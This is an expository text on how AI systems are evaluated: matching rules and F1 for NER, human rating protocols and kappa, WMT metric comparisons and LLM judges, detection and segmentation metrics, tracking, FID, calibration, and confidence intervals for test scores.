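In some language tasks, the system marks parts of an existing text. In named-entity recognition, for example, it marks the names of people, places and organisations. Evaluators use precision, recall and F1, but they first have to decide what counts as a match.

For example, the ground truth for the sentence "Dr Maria Silva moved from Porto to the University of Leeds" has three names: "Maria Silva", "Porto" and "University of Leeds". The system marks "Dr Maria Silva", "Porto" and "Leeds", with the right type for each.

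| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact boundaries | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Credit for the share of characters that overlap | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Any overlap counts as correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Exact matching counts a boundary mistake as two errors, a false positive for the span the system marked and a false negative for the one it missed. If the system had left out Maria Silva, its F1 would have risen to 0.40. Exact matching can still be the right choice, for example when software has to remove names from medical records and a leftover surname would identify the patient. For a search index, partial credit may be more sensible.

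Translation researchers face the same choice when they test programs that mark errors in a translation. The WMT26 (2026) rules match each marked error with at most one true error and give credit in proportion to the characters the two share. Serious errors count four times as much as minor ones. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of AI translation evaluators, uses micro averaging because macro averaging over text segments can give too high a score to a program that misses many errors.

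### Human ratings

People can recognise a good paraphrase, so their ratings are the usual standard for judging automated metrics. The simplest protocol in the ISO/IEC draft is the mean opinion score, the average of individual ratings. Speech researchers commonly ask listeners to rate a synthetic voice from 1 to 5. Ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1 have the same mean as four ratings of 3, so the average can hide the fact that half the listeners strongly disliked the voice.

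The draft also includes more specialised listening tests. In a diagnostic rhyme test, a listener hears one of two words that differ in one sound, such as "veal" and "feel", and chooses which it was. This measures whether speech is intelligible, regardless of what the listener thinks of the voice. In MUSHRA, listeners rate several versions of a recording side by side, including a hidden copy of the original. A listener who gives the original a low rating is probably not paying attention.

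Expert error annotation gives more detail than a single rating. Under the MQM protocol, as Lavie and colleagues describe it, an annotator marks each error in a translation and assigns it a category and a severity. A minor error usually deducts 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with one major error, such as a wrong dose, and one minor error, such as a clumsy phrase, would score −6. In the quicker ESA protocol, annotators mark errors and their severity but not their categories, then rate the translation on a slider from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

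Developers can better see what to fix when errors are counted by type rather than combined into an average score. *Hy-MT3* (2026), by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, analyzes 5,000 outputs from the team's previous translation model. An AI evaluator found an accuracy problem in 56.0% of them, and omissions or additions in 21.2%.

To measure how much annotators disagree, Tencent asked ten professionals to rate the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten ratings for each translation averaged 15.57 points, so one annotator could easily give 80 to a translation that another rated 65.

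Raw agreement can also look better than it is. Two people who both answer "good" 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of items even if they answer at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts rated the explanations that an AI evaluator had written for its scores. They agreed on 66.00% of items, but would have agreed on 61.24% by chance, given how they used the scale.

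kappa = (0.6600 − 0.6124) / (1 − 0.6124) = 0.12

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the two experts hardly shared a standard for a good explanation. They agreed much more on whether the scores themselves were valid, with a kappa of 0.79. Even careful raters can get a low kappa when nearly every item deserves the same rating, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero.

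### How well automated metrics agree with people

The WMT metrics task is a large, regular comparison between automated metrics and human ratings of translations. The 2025 edition covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each. Annotators rated the translations, mostly with the Error Span Annotation (ESA) protocol. Lavie and colleagues then checked 48 automated evaluators against those ratings.

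For whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of translation systems, this measure takes one p-value from the human ratings and one from the metric, each indicating how strong the evidence is that one system is better. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.40 give a score of 0.62. For segments, which are paragraph-sized pieces of text, they measured how often the metric ranked two translations of the same segment in the same order as the annotator, with ties included.

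In 2026 the organisers changed the segment measure to one that correlates differences in human scores with differences in metric scores. *Hy-MT3* reproduces those results for eight translation directions. The two years also used different languages and systems, so the table is only useful for comparing methods within the same year.

| Method | 2025 systems | 2025 segments | 2026 systems | 2026 segments |
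|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
| chrF (character n-grams) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

In 2025, the simple overlap metrics BLEU and chrF beat COMET-22 at ranking systems, against the trend of recent years. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they note that the texts were longer and harder than before and the languages more varied. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, was the best at ranking systems but poor at ranking individual translations. A control program that read only the translation scored 0.494 on individual translations, slightly above GPT-4.1. By 2026, the best language models led at ranking both systems and individual translations.

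A metric that ranks systems well can still be unreliable for checking single translations. Some 2025 systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, and annotators rated many of these outputs as close to worthless. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator could detect translations this bad, using the cut-off score that worked best for each. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, Claude 4 73% and BLEU only 18%.

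Reference quality limits some of these metrics too. In the 2025 human ratings, professional reference translations ranked 9th to 11th of 19 for English to Russian, behind several machine systems. The agreement of BLEU, chrF and BERTScore with human ratings was about 0.15 lower where references were poor than where they were good. WMT26 planned to use references made by correcting machine translations or by generating them automatically. If these were weak, they could have made chrF and BERTScore perform worse in the 2026 comparison, but they would not have affected the language models that judged without a reference.

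WMT still bases its official rankings of translation systems on human evaluation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released early results from automated metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, but warned that these might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. They said human evaluation, which they described as more reliable, would replace the preliminary ranking.

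### Language models as judges

An evaluator can use a language model as a judge by giving it the task, the output to be scored, scoring instructions and, optionally, a reference answer. The model can then rate answers to open questions, for which BLEU would be nearly useless. It is also much cheaper than a panel of experts, although its ratings can change with the wording of the instructions.

The WMT results are strong evidence for using language models to judge translations. Small models may be enough for some of this work. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of translation systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did.

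Results in law and medicine are more mixed. *LexRubric* (2026) tested a judge that checked legal answers against a list of specific criteria. Its decisions matched those of three legal experts 79% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.59. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement with experts between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%. But these figures can depend on how researchers define agreement. If a judge has to match only one expert, and enough experts disagree, almost any answer will count as agreement. One judge in the review matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

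Human disagreement also limits what a judge can achieve. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the study had only ten pairs of reports.

Other studies found that AI judges agree with one another more than with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three people and three AI judges rated the same 300 items. Correlations were 0.79 to 0.86 between AI judges, 0.69 to 0.72 between people, and 0.59 to 0.70 between the first human rater and the three AI judges. An evaluator who checked only whether the AI judges agreed with one another would have overestimated how well they matched human opinion.

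AI judges agreed less closely with people in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges were consistent with one another, but their correlation with the average human rating was only 0.16 to 0.33. This may be partly because nearly all the human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, which left few differences for an AI judge to match. The study still advises against simply replacing people with an AI judge.

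A single judge can also be consistent without being accurate, because a biased judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Tencent ran its AI evaluator ten times on each of the 651 translations and found an average standard deviation of 3.31 points, against 15.57 for the ten annotators. It concluded that the evaluator was far more consistent than people, but it was comparing repeated scores from one evaluator with scores from ten different people. Better evidence for the evaluator is that it chose the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator. The correct answers came from expert revisions of the annotators' own scores, which if anything favoured the annotators.

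A judge that works on human writing may fail on AI writing, which is usually what evaluators want to test. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether judges could replace a human reviewer of German legal answers, using a scale from 0 to 1 with a pass mark of 0.5. Compared with five reviewers on human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 0.60, while two other models scored 0.20 or less. In a separate comparison with the expert who had created the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on human-written answers and 0.00 on AI-written ones. Five reviewers are too few for a firm conclusion, but an evaluator would be wise to check a judge on the same kind of text it will score.

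The ISO/IEC draft has no heading for language models as judges. Its section on learned metrics could include them, but the last metrics it lists for sequence generation are BERTScore and COMET. A rule for judges would need to address reproducibility, because nobody can repeat a test after a company changes or withdraws the commercial model used as the judge. Open models of the size that Guttmann and colleagues tested would avoid that problem, because an evaluator can keep a copy. The comment period has closed, and the committee could still add judges before publication.

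## How is the accuracy of a vision system measured?

Many vision systems locate objects as well as naming them. The box a system draws around a pedestrian will almost never match the annotator's box exactly, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when it is close enough. The draft European standard for vision, prEN 18281, collects such rules, along with metrics for tasks from outlining tumours to generating pictures.

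### What the draft standard covers

In its draft of March 2026, CEN-CENELEC divides evaluation into three kinds:

- Ground-truth-based evaluation compares the output directly with labelled data. It suits tasks with a well-defined right answer, such as object detection.
- Generative evaluation is for tasks with many acceptable results, such as creating an image. The metrics compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones.
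- Semantic evaluation is for tasks such as captioning a photograph. The evaluator has to judge whether the output and the reference mean the same thing, even if the words differ.

The draft then defines metrics under 39 alphabetical headings and matches them to tasks. It covers only automated methods. CEN-CENELEC mentions human judgement as a way to assess how realistic an image looks but gives no protocol for it, whereas the language draft includes several protocols for human raters.

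The draft requires metric computations to be fully reproducible. This matters for vision systems because many vision metrics have settings that can change the score even when the system's output stays the same.

### Deciding whether a box is correct

Evaluators usually measure how well a system's box fits the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and the system draws a box of the same size 2 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67.

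IoU = 80 / 120 = 0.67

The evaluator sets a threshold beforehand. This box is a match at a threshold of 0.5 and a miss at 0.75.

The Dice coefficient measures the same overlap by dividing twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which here gives 160 / 200 = 0.8. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) points out that reporting both scores adds no information, because either can be calculated from the other.

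The same error in position lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a predicted box is the right size but 2 pixels too far to the left, its IoU is 0.96 for an object of 100 by 100 pixels and 0.33 for one of 4 by 4. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for medical images, recommends a lower IoU threshold when objects are small.

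Next, the evaluator pairs boxes with objects. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for an environmental survey robot, follows the usual rule that each real object can produce at most one true positive. If a detector draws three good boxes around one pedestrian, one is a true positive and two are false positives. An object without a matching box is a false negative. True negatives aren't counted, because nobody can count all the places where a detector correctly drew nothing. Classification accuracy and specificity can't be used for detection because both require that count.

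The pairing method can also affect the result. Suppose two people's true boxes, each 10 pixels wide and equally tall, start 5 pixels apart horizontally. The detector's more confident box is 2 pixels to the right of the true box for the person on the left, and its other box is 2 pixels to the left of that same true box. Software commonly starts with the most confident box and pairs it with the object it fits best, here the person on the left, with an IoU of 0.67. The other box can then be paired only with the person on the right, with an IoU of 0.18, so it counts as a false positive and that person counts as missed.

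*Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which looks for the best overall pairing. It would match the confident box to the right person, with an IoU of 0.54, and both boxes would count as correct. An evaluator who reports only the IoU threshold leaves out the choice of matching method.

In video, counting every frame can hide missed objects. If a detector finds one slow pedestrian in all 500 frames where the pedestrian appears, but misses five cyclists who appear for 10 frames each, its recall over frames is 91%. The plan in *Zephyron* adds event recall, which counts each encounter once. The detector found one of the six people, so its event recall is 17%.

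### Average precision

Most detectors give each box a confidence score. Setting a high cut-off for keeping boxes results in few false alarms but many missed objects, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Average precision (AP) summarises the results over all cut-offs.

Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector draws five boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence, with precision and recall recalculated after each one.

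| Confidence | IoU with nearest pedestrian | Result at threshold 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | True positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | False positive (same pedestrian again) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | True positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | True positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | False positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the precision-recall curve. CEN-CENELEC defines AP as a weighted sum of the precisions, in which each weight is the increase in recall since the previous cut-off:

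AP = sum of (Rn − Rn−1) × Pn = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.60

Recall rises only when the detector finds a new pedestrian, so the two false positives add nothing to the score. They still reduce it by lowering the precision calculated at each correct box ranked after them.

At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the box with an IoU of 0.67 becomes a false positive and AP falls to 0.38. To reward precise boxes, developers often average AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which gives 0.40 here. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for vision models, credits this practice to COCO, Microsoft's benchmark of everyday photographs. COCO also reports AP separately at 0.50 and 0.75, and for small, medium and large objects.

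Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for all object classes. If AP is 0.40 for pedestrians and 0.80 for cars, mAP is 0.60, even if the images contain many more cars than pedestrians.

### Why average precision scores may not match

Even at the same threshold of 0.5, the score for the five boxes in the table depends on the formula. CEN-CENELEC notes that its formula differs from the trapezoid rule, which measures the area under the curve after joining the points with straight lines. The trapezoid rule would give 0.57. COCO uses interpolation, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that this method averages precision over a fixed set of recall levels. At each level, it takes the highest precision that the detector reaches at that recall or higher. A copy of COCO's evaluation code on Hugging Face, a website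 for sharing AI models and software, uses 101 levels by default, which would give the five boxes a score of 0.63.

Benchmarks also differ in how they handle boxes with equal confidence. Reinke and colleagues found that COCO processes such boxes one by one, while Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, processes them together. If there is one object and two equally confident boxes, only one of them correct, COCO's method gives 1.0 or 0.5 depending on which box comes first, while the Cityscapes method gives 0.5.

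Different metrics sometimes share a name. In 2018 the organisers of a well-known competition on outlining cells introduced a "mean average precision" in which precision was TP / (TP + FP + FN). For the five boxes, that formula gives 3/6, or 50%, whereas ordinary precision is 3/5, or 60%. Reinke and colleagues found that several influential papers later adopted this definition. *Event-based Civil Infrastructure Visual Defect Detection* (2025) defines AP for a class as its average precision over IoU thresholds, without using recall. Taken literally, that definition would give a perfect score to a detector that marked one crack precisely and missed fifty others.

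### Segmentation: overlap and boundary distance

In segmentation, the system labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, for example to outline an organ in a scan. Evaluators can again use IoU or Dice, which for pixels is the same as F1. They can also measure how far the system's outline is from the correct one, for example with the Hausdorff distance. To compute it, software measures the distance from every point on each outline to the nearest point on the other, and reports the longest of these distances.

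These two kinds of metric can rank the same results differently. Suppose the true region is a 100 by 100 mm square and each pixel is 1 mm wide. One program outlines the region perfectly but also marks a stray pixel 50 mm away. Another draws the outline 5 mm inside the true edge on every side.

| Output | Dice | Hausdorff distance | 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect outline plus one stray pixel | 1.00 | about 50 mm | 0 mm |
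| Outline 5 mm too small on every side | 0.90 | 7.1 mm | 5.6 mm |

The program with the stray pixel scores better on Dice, while the one that drew the region too small scores better on Hausdorff distance. In radiotherapy, the smaller outline could leave 19% of a tumour untreated, while a stray pixel might be easy to remove. The 95th-percentile version of the Hausdorff distance leaves out the most distant 5% of each outline, so the stray pixel no longer affects the score. This is useful if the pixel is noise, but not if it is a false report of a second tumour.

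Other metrics average the distances or allow a tolerance. The normalised surface distance is the share of both outlines that lies within a chosen distance of the other, so it can ignore small differences between annotators. The tolerance needs to be chosen carefully because a small change can greatly alter the score. For the outline that is 5 mm too small, the score is 0 at a tolerance of 4 mm and 0.95 at 5 mm.

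*Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) recommends combining an overlap metric with a boundary metric, because overlap alone does not capture an object's shape and a comparison of outlines may miss a hole inside the object.

The measured distance between two boundaries also depends on the program that computes it. In *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024) ran 11 open-source tools on 80 pairs of tumour outlines from mammograms and 1,559 pairs of organ outlines from radiotherapy scans. For the same pair of outlines, some tools' Hausdorff distances differed by more than 100 mm. Some differences between tools were statistically significant, so a researcher could appear to improve a system just by switching software.

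The tools find the boundary in a grid of pixels in different ways, and one ignores pixel size. On a mammogram with 0.07 mm pixels, it would report a 0.7 mm gap as 10. The eight tools that offer a 95th-percentile version calculate it in three ways. Four take the percentile separately in each direction, from the true outline to the predicted one and back, and report the larger value. For the outline that is too small, this gives 5.6 mm. One tool averages the two values, which gives 5.3 mm, and three pool all the distances before taking the percentile, which gives 5.0 mm.

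The definition of the Hausdorff distance in CEN-CENELEC's draft includes the formula but no method for finding the boundary. Without one, two evaluators could follow the definition and still get different scores. Such practical details belong in the draft's chapter on tasks.

### Tracking objects through a video

A tracker has to find each object in every frame and recognise it as the same object over time. Evaluators often give each object a number and check whether the tracker keeps its own numbering consistent. Older metrics tend to emphasise one of these tasks, with MOTA mostly reflecting detection and IDF1 mostly reflecting identity. *HOTA* (2020) introduced Higher Order Tracking Accuracy to balance the two tasks.

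HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy is TP / (TP + FN + FP), counted over all frames. Association accuracy is the average of a score computed for each correct detection, which matches a true object to a tracker number. The score is the count of frames in the whole video where that object and tracker number are matched, divided by that count plus the number of frames where either appears without the other.

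Suppose one person is visible for 100 frames. The table compares two trackers whose boxes all fit perfectly. The first finds the person in every frame but assigns a new ID number halfway through. The second keeps the same ID number but finds the person in only half the frames.

| Tracker | Detection accuracy | Association accuracy | HOTA | IDF1 | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every frame, changes number once | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
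| Keeps number, finds half the frames | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

MOTA treats the change of identity number as a single error among 100 detections, but in a count of shop visitors, that error would count one customer twice. IDF1 ranks the trackers in the opposite order from MOTA. HOTA combines separate scores for detection and identity, so a developer can see which of the two to work on.

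The box-fitting threshold also matters in tracking. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking systems, describes the usual procedure of averaging HOTA over 19 IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. CEN-CENELEC requires evaluators to state the threshold used to pair detections with objects.

The draft's explanation of the formula could still cause mistakes because it describes each term in the sum as belonging to an object, while the review has one term for each correct detection. A programmer who added one term per object but divided by the number of detections would get 0.07 instead of 0.71 for the tracker that changes number.

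### Scoring generated images

When a system generates a picture of a beach, there is no single correct picture to compare it with. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) therefore compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones:

1. A neural network trained on photographs, usually Inception V3, turns each image into a list of numbers called features.
2. For each set, software calculates the mean of the features and their covariance, which describes how they vary together.
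3. The software treats each set as a normal distribution, the multidimensional form of the bell curve, and calculates the distance between the two.

FID = ‖μ1 − μ2‖² + Tr(Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1Σ2)^(1/2))

Here μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower scores are better. The formula in the draft appears to lack the square and the factor of 2. This is presumably a misprint, because two identical sets of images should score zero according to the draft, but they would not with the formula as written.

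With only one feature per image, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose images have a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation as the real ones scores 1. A generator whose images have the right mean but a standard deviation of 1 also scores 1, because its images are too alike. A developer can't determine from the score alone which problem to fix.

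CEN-CENELEC states that two distributions are identical when FID is zero. This is true only if the features follow normal distributions. If a feature has a value of 3 in half the real images and 7 in the other half, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2. A generator whose values are normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation would have an FID of zero, even though its most common values would be near 5 and no real image has a value near 5.

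FID also misses faults that don't change the overall statistics. A generator that copied its training photographs could score very well. A generator that drew a dog whenever the user asked for a cat, and vice versa, could also score very well if the test asked for equal numbers of each. And since FID scores a whole set of images, it cannot show whether a particular image has a hand with six fingers.

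The draft also describes using FID to compare training images with those a system processes in operation. A high score would be a sign of a distribution shift, but wouldn't show how much the shift affects the system's results.

### Is the system's confidence justified?

If a mole classifier reports 90% confidence, a doctor may reasonably expect it to be correct about nine times in ten. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, software sorts the answers into equal-width ranges of confidence, called bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers.

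ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

CEN-CENELEC requires evaluators to state the number of bins because it can greatly change the result. Suppose a system gives 50 answers with 65% confidence, of which 40 are correct, and 50 answers with 85% confidence, of which 35 are correct. With ten bins, the two groups fall into different bins. The system is underconfident by 15 points in one and overconfident by 15 points in the other, so ECE is 0.15. With two bins, all 100 answers fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. ECE is then zero, even though the system is right more often when it is less confident.

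Using more bins doesn't always help, because each bin then contains fewer answers and its results depend more on chance. Reinke and colleagues warn that common calibration metrics can overestimate or underestimate the true error on small test sets.

A low ECE does not make a system useful either. If 5% of photographs show melanoma and a program gives every photograph a 5% risk, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. This problem caused a major debate during the development of *Metrics Reloaded*. Several experts wanted to rely only on proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). The program's Brier score would be 0.0475, and a system that gave higher risks to the patients with melanoma could get a lower, better score.

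### Metrics Reloaded

The project grew out of concern that researchers often choose metrics by habit. Reinke and colleagues examined 138 medical imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2022. Their 2025 article reports that the organisers of 24% justified their metrics by common practice, and more than half gave no reason. The organisers of three competitions unknowingly included the same metric twice in their ranking, under different names.

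Maier-Hein and colleagues developed their recommendations between 2020 and 2022 in a consortium of 73 experts. They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer a series of surveys and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds. The process included five workshops, nine surveys and public feedback through social media. Each of the final guide's ten parts needed more than 75% agreement. All ten passed, and at most 7% of the experts disagreed with any part. *Nature Methods* published the guide in 2024 together with the catalogue by Reinke and colleagues, which lists 37 sources of error.

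A user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as the size of the structures, the importance of their boundaries and the class balance. Decision trees then use these properties to select suitable metrics. The table gives worked examples of some of the main pitfalls.

| Pitfall | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Using a pixel metric when every object matters | A program outlines a tumour of 10,000 pixels and misses four of 50 pixels each. Dice is 0.99, but it found only one tumour in five. | Count the detected objects as well. |
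| Ignoring the size of the structure | A program misses one row of pixels. Dice is 0.995 for a square of 100 by 100 pixels and 0.80 for one of 3 by 3. | Add a boundary metric, or treat very small structures as a detection task. |
| Averaging over images that are not independent | Nine scans of one patient score 0.9 and one scan of another scores 0.3. The mean is 0.84 over scans but 0.60 over patients. | Respect the grouping of the data when averaging. |
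| Testing at a single cut-off | A detector looks poor at one confidence level but would do well at another. | Add a metric that covers many cut-offs, such as AP. |

The general advice is to choose several metrics with different strengths, based on what users need from the system. Maier-Hein and colleagues say that developers should not pick a metric just because they trained the system to optimise it.

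The evidence for the guide is mostly expert agreement. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the best metric, so they relied on consensus, public comments and trial applications to medical problems. None of these methods tests whether researchers who follow the advice choose systems that work better for patients. The guide also does not cover robustness, and it covers only tasks whose answers are categories.

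Its software has drawn criticism too. In *MeshMetrics*, Podobnik and Vrtovec (2025) compared the project's code with a new program that represents outlines as connected lines or surfaces instead of pixels. On mammograms resampled to 1 mm pixels, the two programs' 95th-percentile Hausdorff distances differed by up to 84.8 mm. Results from Google DeepMind's tool differed from the new program's by at most 6.7 mm. Podobnik and Vrtovec wrote the reference program themselves, but they give a mathematical reason to prefer it. Its results approach the exact distance as the lines and surfaces become finer, which is not generally true of pixel methods.

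Researchers seem to value the guide, though its effect on their work is harder to judge. Participants in a workshop described in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) called it an important step towards a standard framework for evaluating medical AI. By 2025 the project had an online tool with shortcuts for 21 common uses, and the team was extending the guide to image synthesis, image reconstruction and surgery.

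The European draft only partly matches the guide. It lists Dice, average surface distances and the Hausdorff distance, but its table of contents has no entry for the normalised surface distance, the guide's default boundary metric when annotations are imprecise, as they often are in medicine.

### Models that combine images and text

A growing number of models answer questions about pictures in words. CEN-CENELEC's semantic evaluation is meant for such tasks, and its companion draft on vision tasks, prEN 18288, describes answering questions about images, captioning and visual grounding. But the table of contents of prEN 18281 has no section on evaluating these three tasks, so evaluators would have to rely largely on the language standard.

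Text metrics would have the same weaknesses when used to score image captions. If the reference caption is "a dog chasing a cat" and the model writes "a cat chasing a dog", the two contain the same words, so the model's caption gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. An evaluator would need human judges or a language model judge to detect the mistake.

These models can also detect objects by writing box coordinates as text, often without confidence scores. *Éclair* (2025), which presents a model that reads document text and layout, explains why mAP is an unfair measure for such models. Without confidence scores, a model has only one pair of precision and recall values, so it has no precision-recall curve to measure. Suppose a model's boxes have 90% precision and 80% recall. Under the draft's formula, its AP is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A detector that drew the same boxes and ranked all the correct ones first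 would score 0.80.

Some researchers rank a model's boxes by a fixed rule instead of by confidence. *One RL to See Them All* (2025), a study of training methods for image-and-text models, ranks them by area on COCO. Trying other fixed rules on one model changed mAP by only about 0.5 points. However, none of these rules measures the model's actual confidence, so comparisons with ordinary detectors could still be unfair.

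When a system gives no confidence scores, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of reporting a metric based on counts, such as F1 or F-beta. *Éclair* similarly suggests precision and recall, averaged over the IoU thresholds that COCO uses.

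## How certain is a measured score?

A system that classifies 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly scores 95%, but another 1,000 photographs from the same source would probably give a slightly different result. The score is an estimate, and the choice of photographs is only one source of error. Some answers in the ground truth may be wrong, a generative system may answer the same prompt differently each time, and two programs may compute the same metric differently.

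How much the choice of questions matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the institute's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The choice of questions adds no sampling error to benchmark accuracy, because the test contains all the questions of interest. Buyers usually care more about generalized accuracy, since their users will ask other questions. NIST notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

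### Sampling error

For a metric that is a simple proportion, such as classification accuracy or recall, the standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from one random test set to another:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. For 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here gives a range of 93.6% to 96.4%. If evaluators repeated the test with many random test sets, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

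This method breaks down on small tests. If a system answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 questions could prove that the system never makes a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small test sets for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions per test, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For simple proportions they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

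(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%, and it keeps a sensible width even when every answer is correct.

| Result | Score | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 of 1,000 photographs correct | 95% | 93.6% to 96.4% | 93.5% to 96.2% |
| 40 of 50 melanomas found | 80% | 68.9% to 91.1% | 67.0% to 88.8% |
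| 20 of 20 questions correct | 100% | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

The middle row is the mole system from the first section. Its test had 1,000 photographs, but only the 50 that show melanoma count towards recall. The system's measured recall of 80% would pass a specification that requires 75%, but its true recall could easily be below 75%. For the whole interval to lie above 75% at the same score, the developers would need almost 290 melanomas, or about 5,800 photographs if melanoma stayed at 5% of the test set.

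A test without any failures also leaves some doubt. Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials and never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 successes would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but cannot exclude a lower rate. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. To exclude failure rates above one in a million, an evaluator would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

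### Items from the same source

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials were frames from ten videos, and the system either succeeds on every frame of a video or fails on every frame. The evaluator then has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 26%.

Most cases are less extreme. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

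design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items per source, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different sources, and 1 if they are always the same. If the 50 melanoma photographs came from ten patients with five photographs each, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3. The 50 photographs would then give about as much information as 17 from different patients.

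Clustered standard errors correct for this. The software checks whether items from the same source tend to be right or wrong together, and increases the standard error if they do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled the standard error. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it almost doubled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, which has about three questions per passage, the increase was only 10%.

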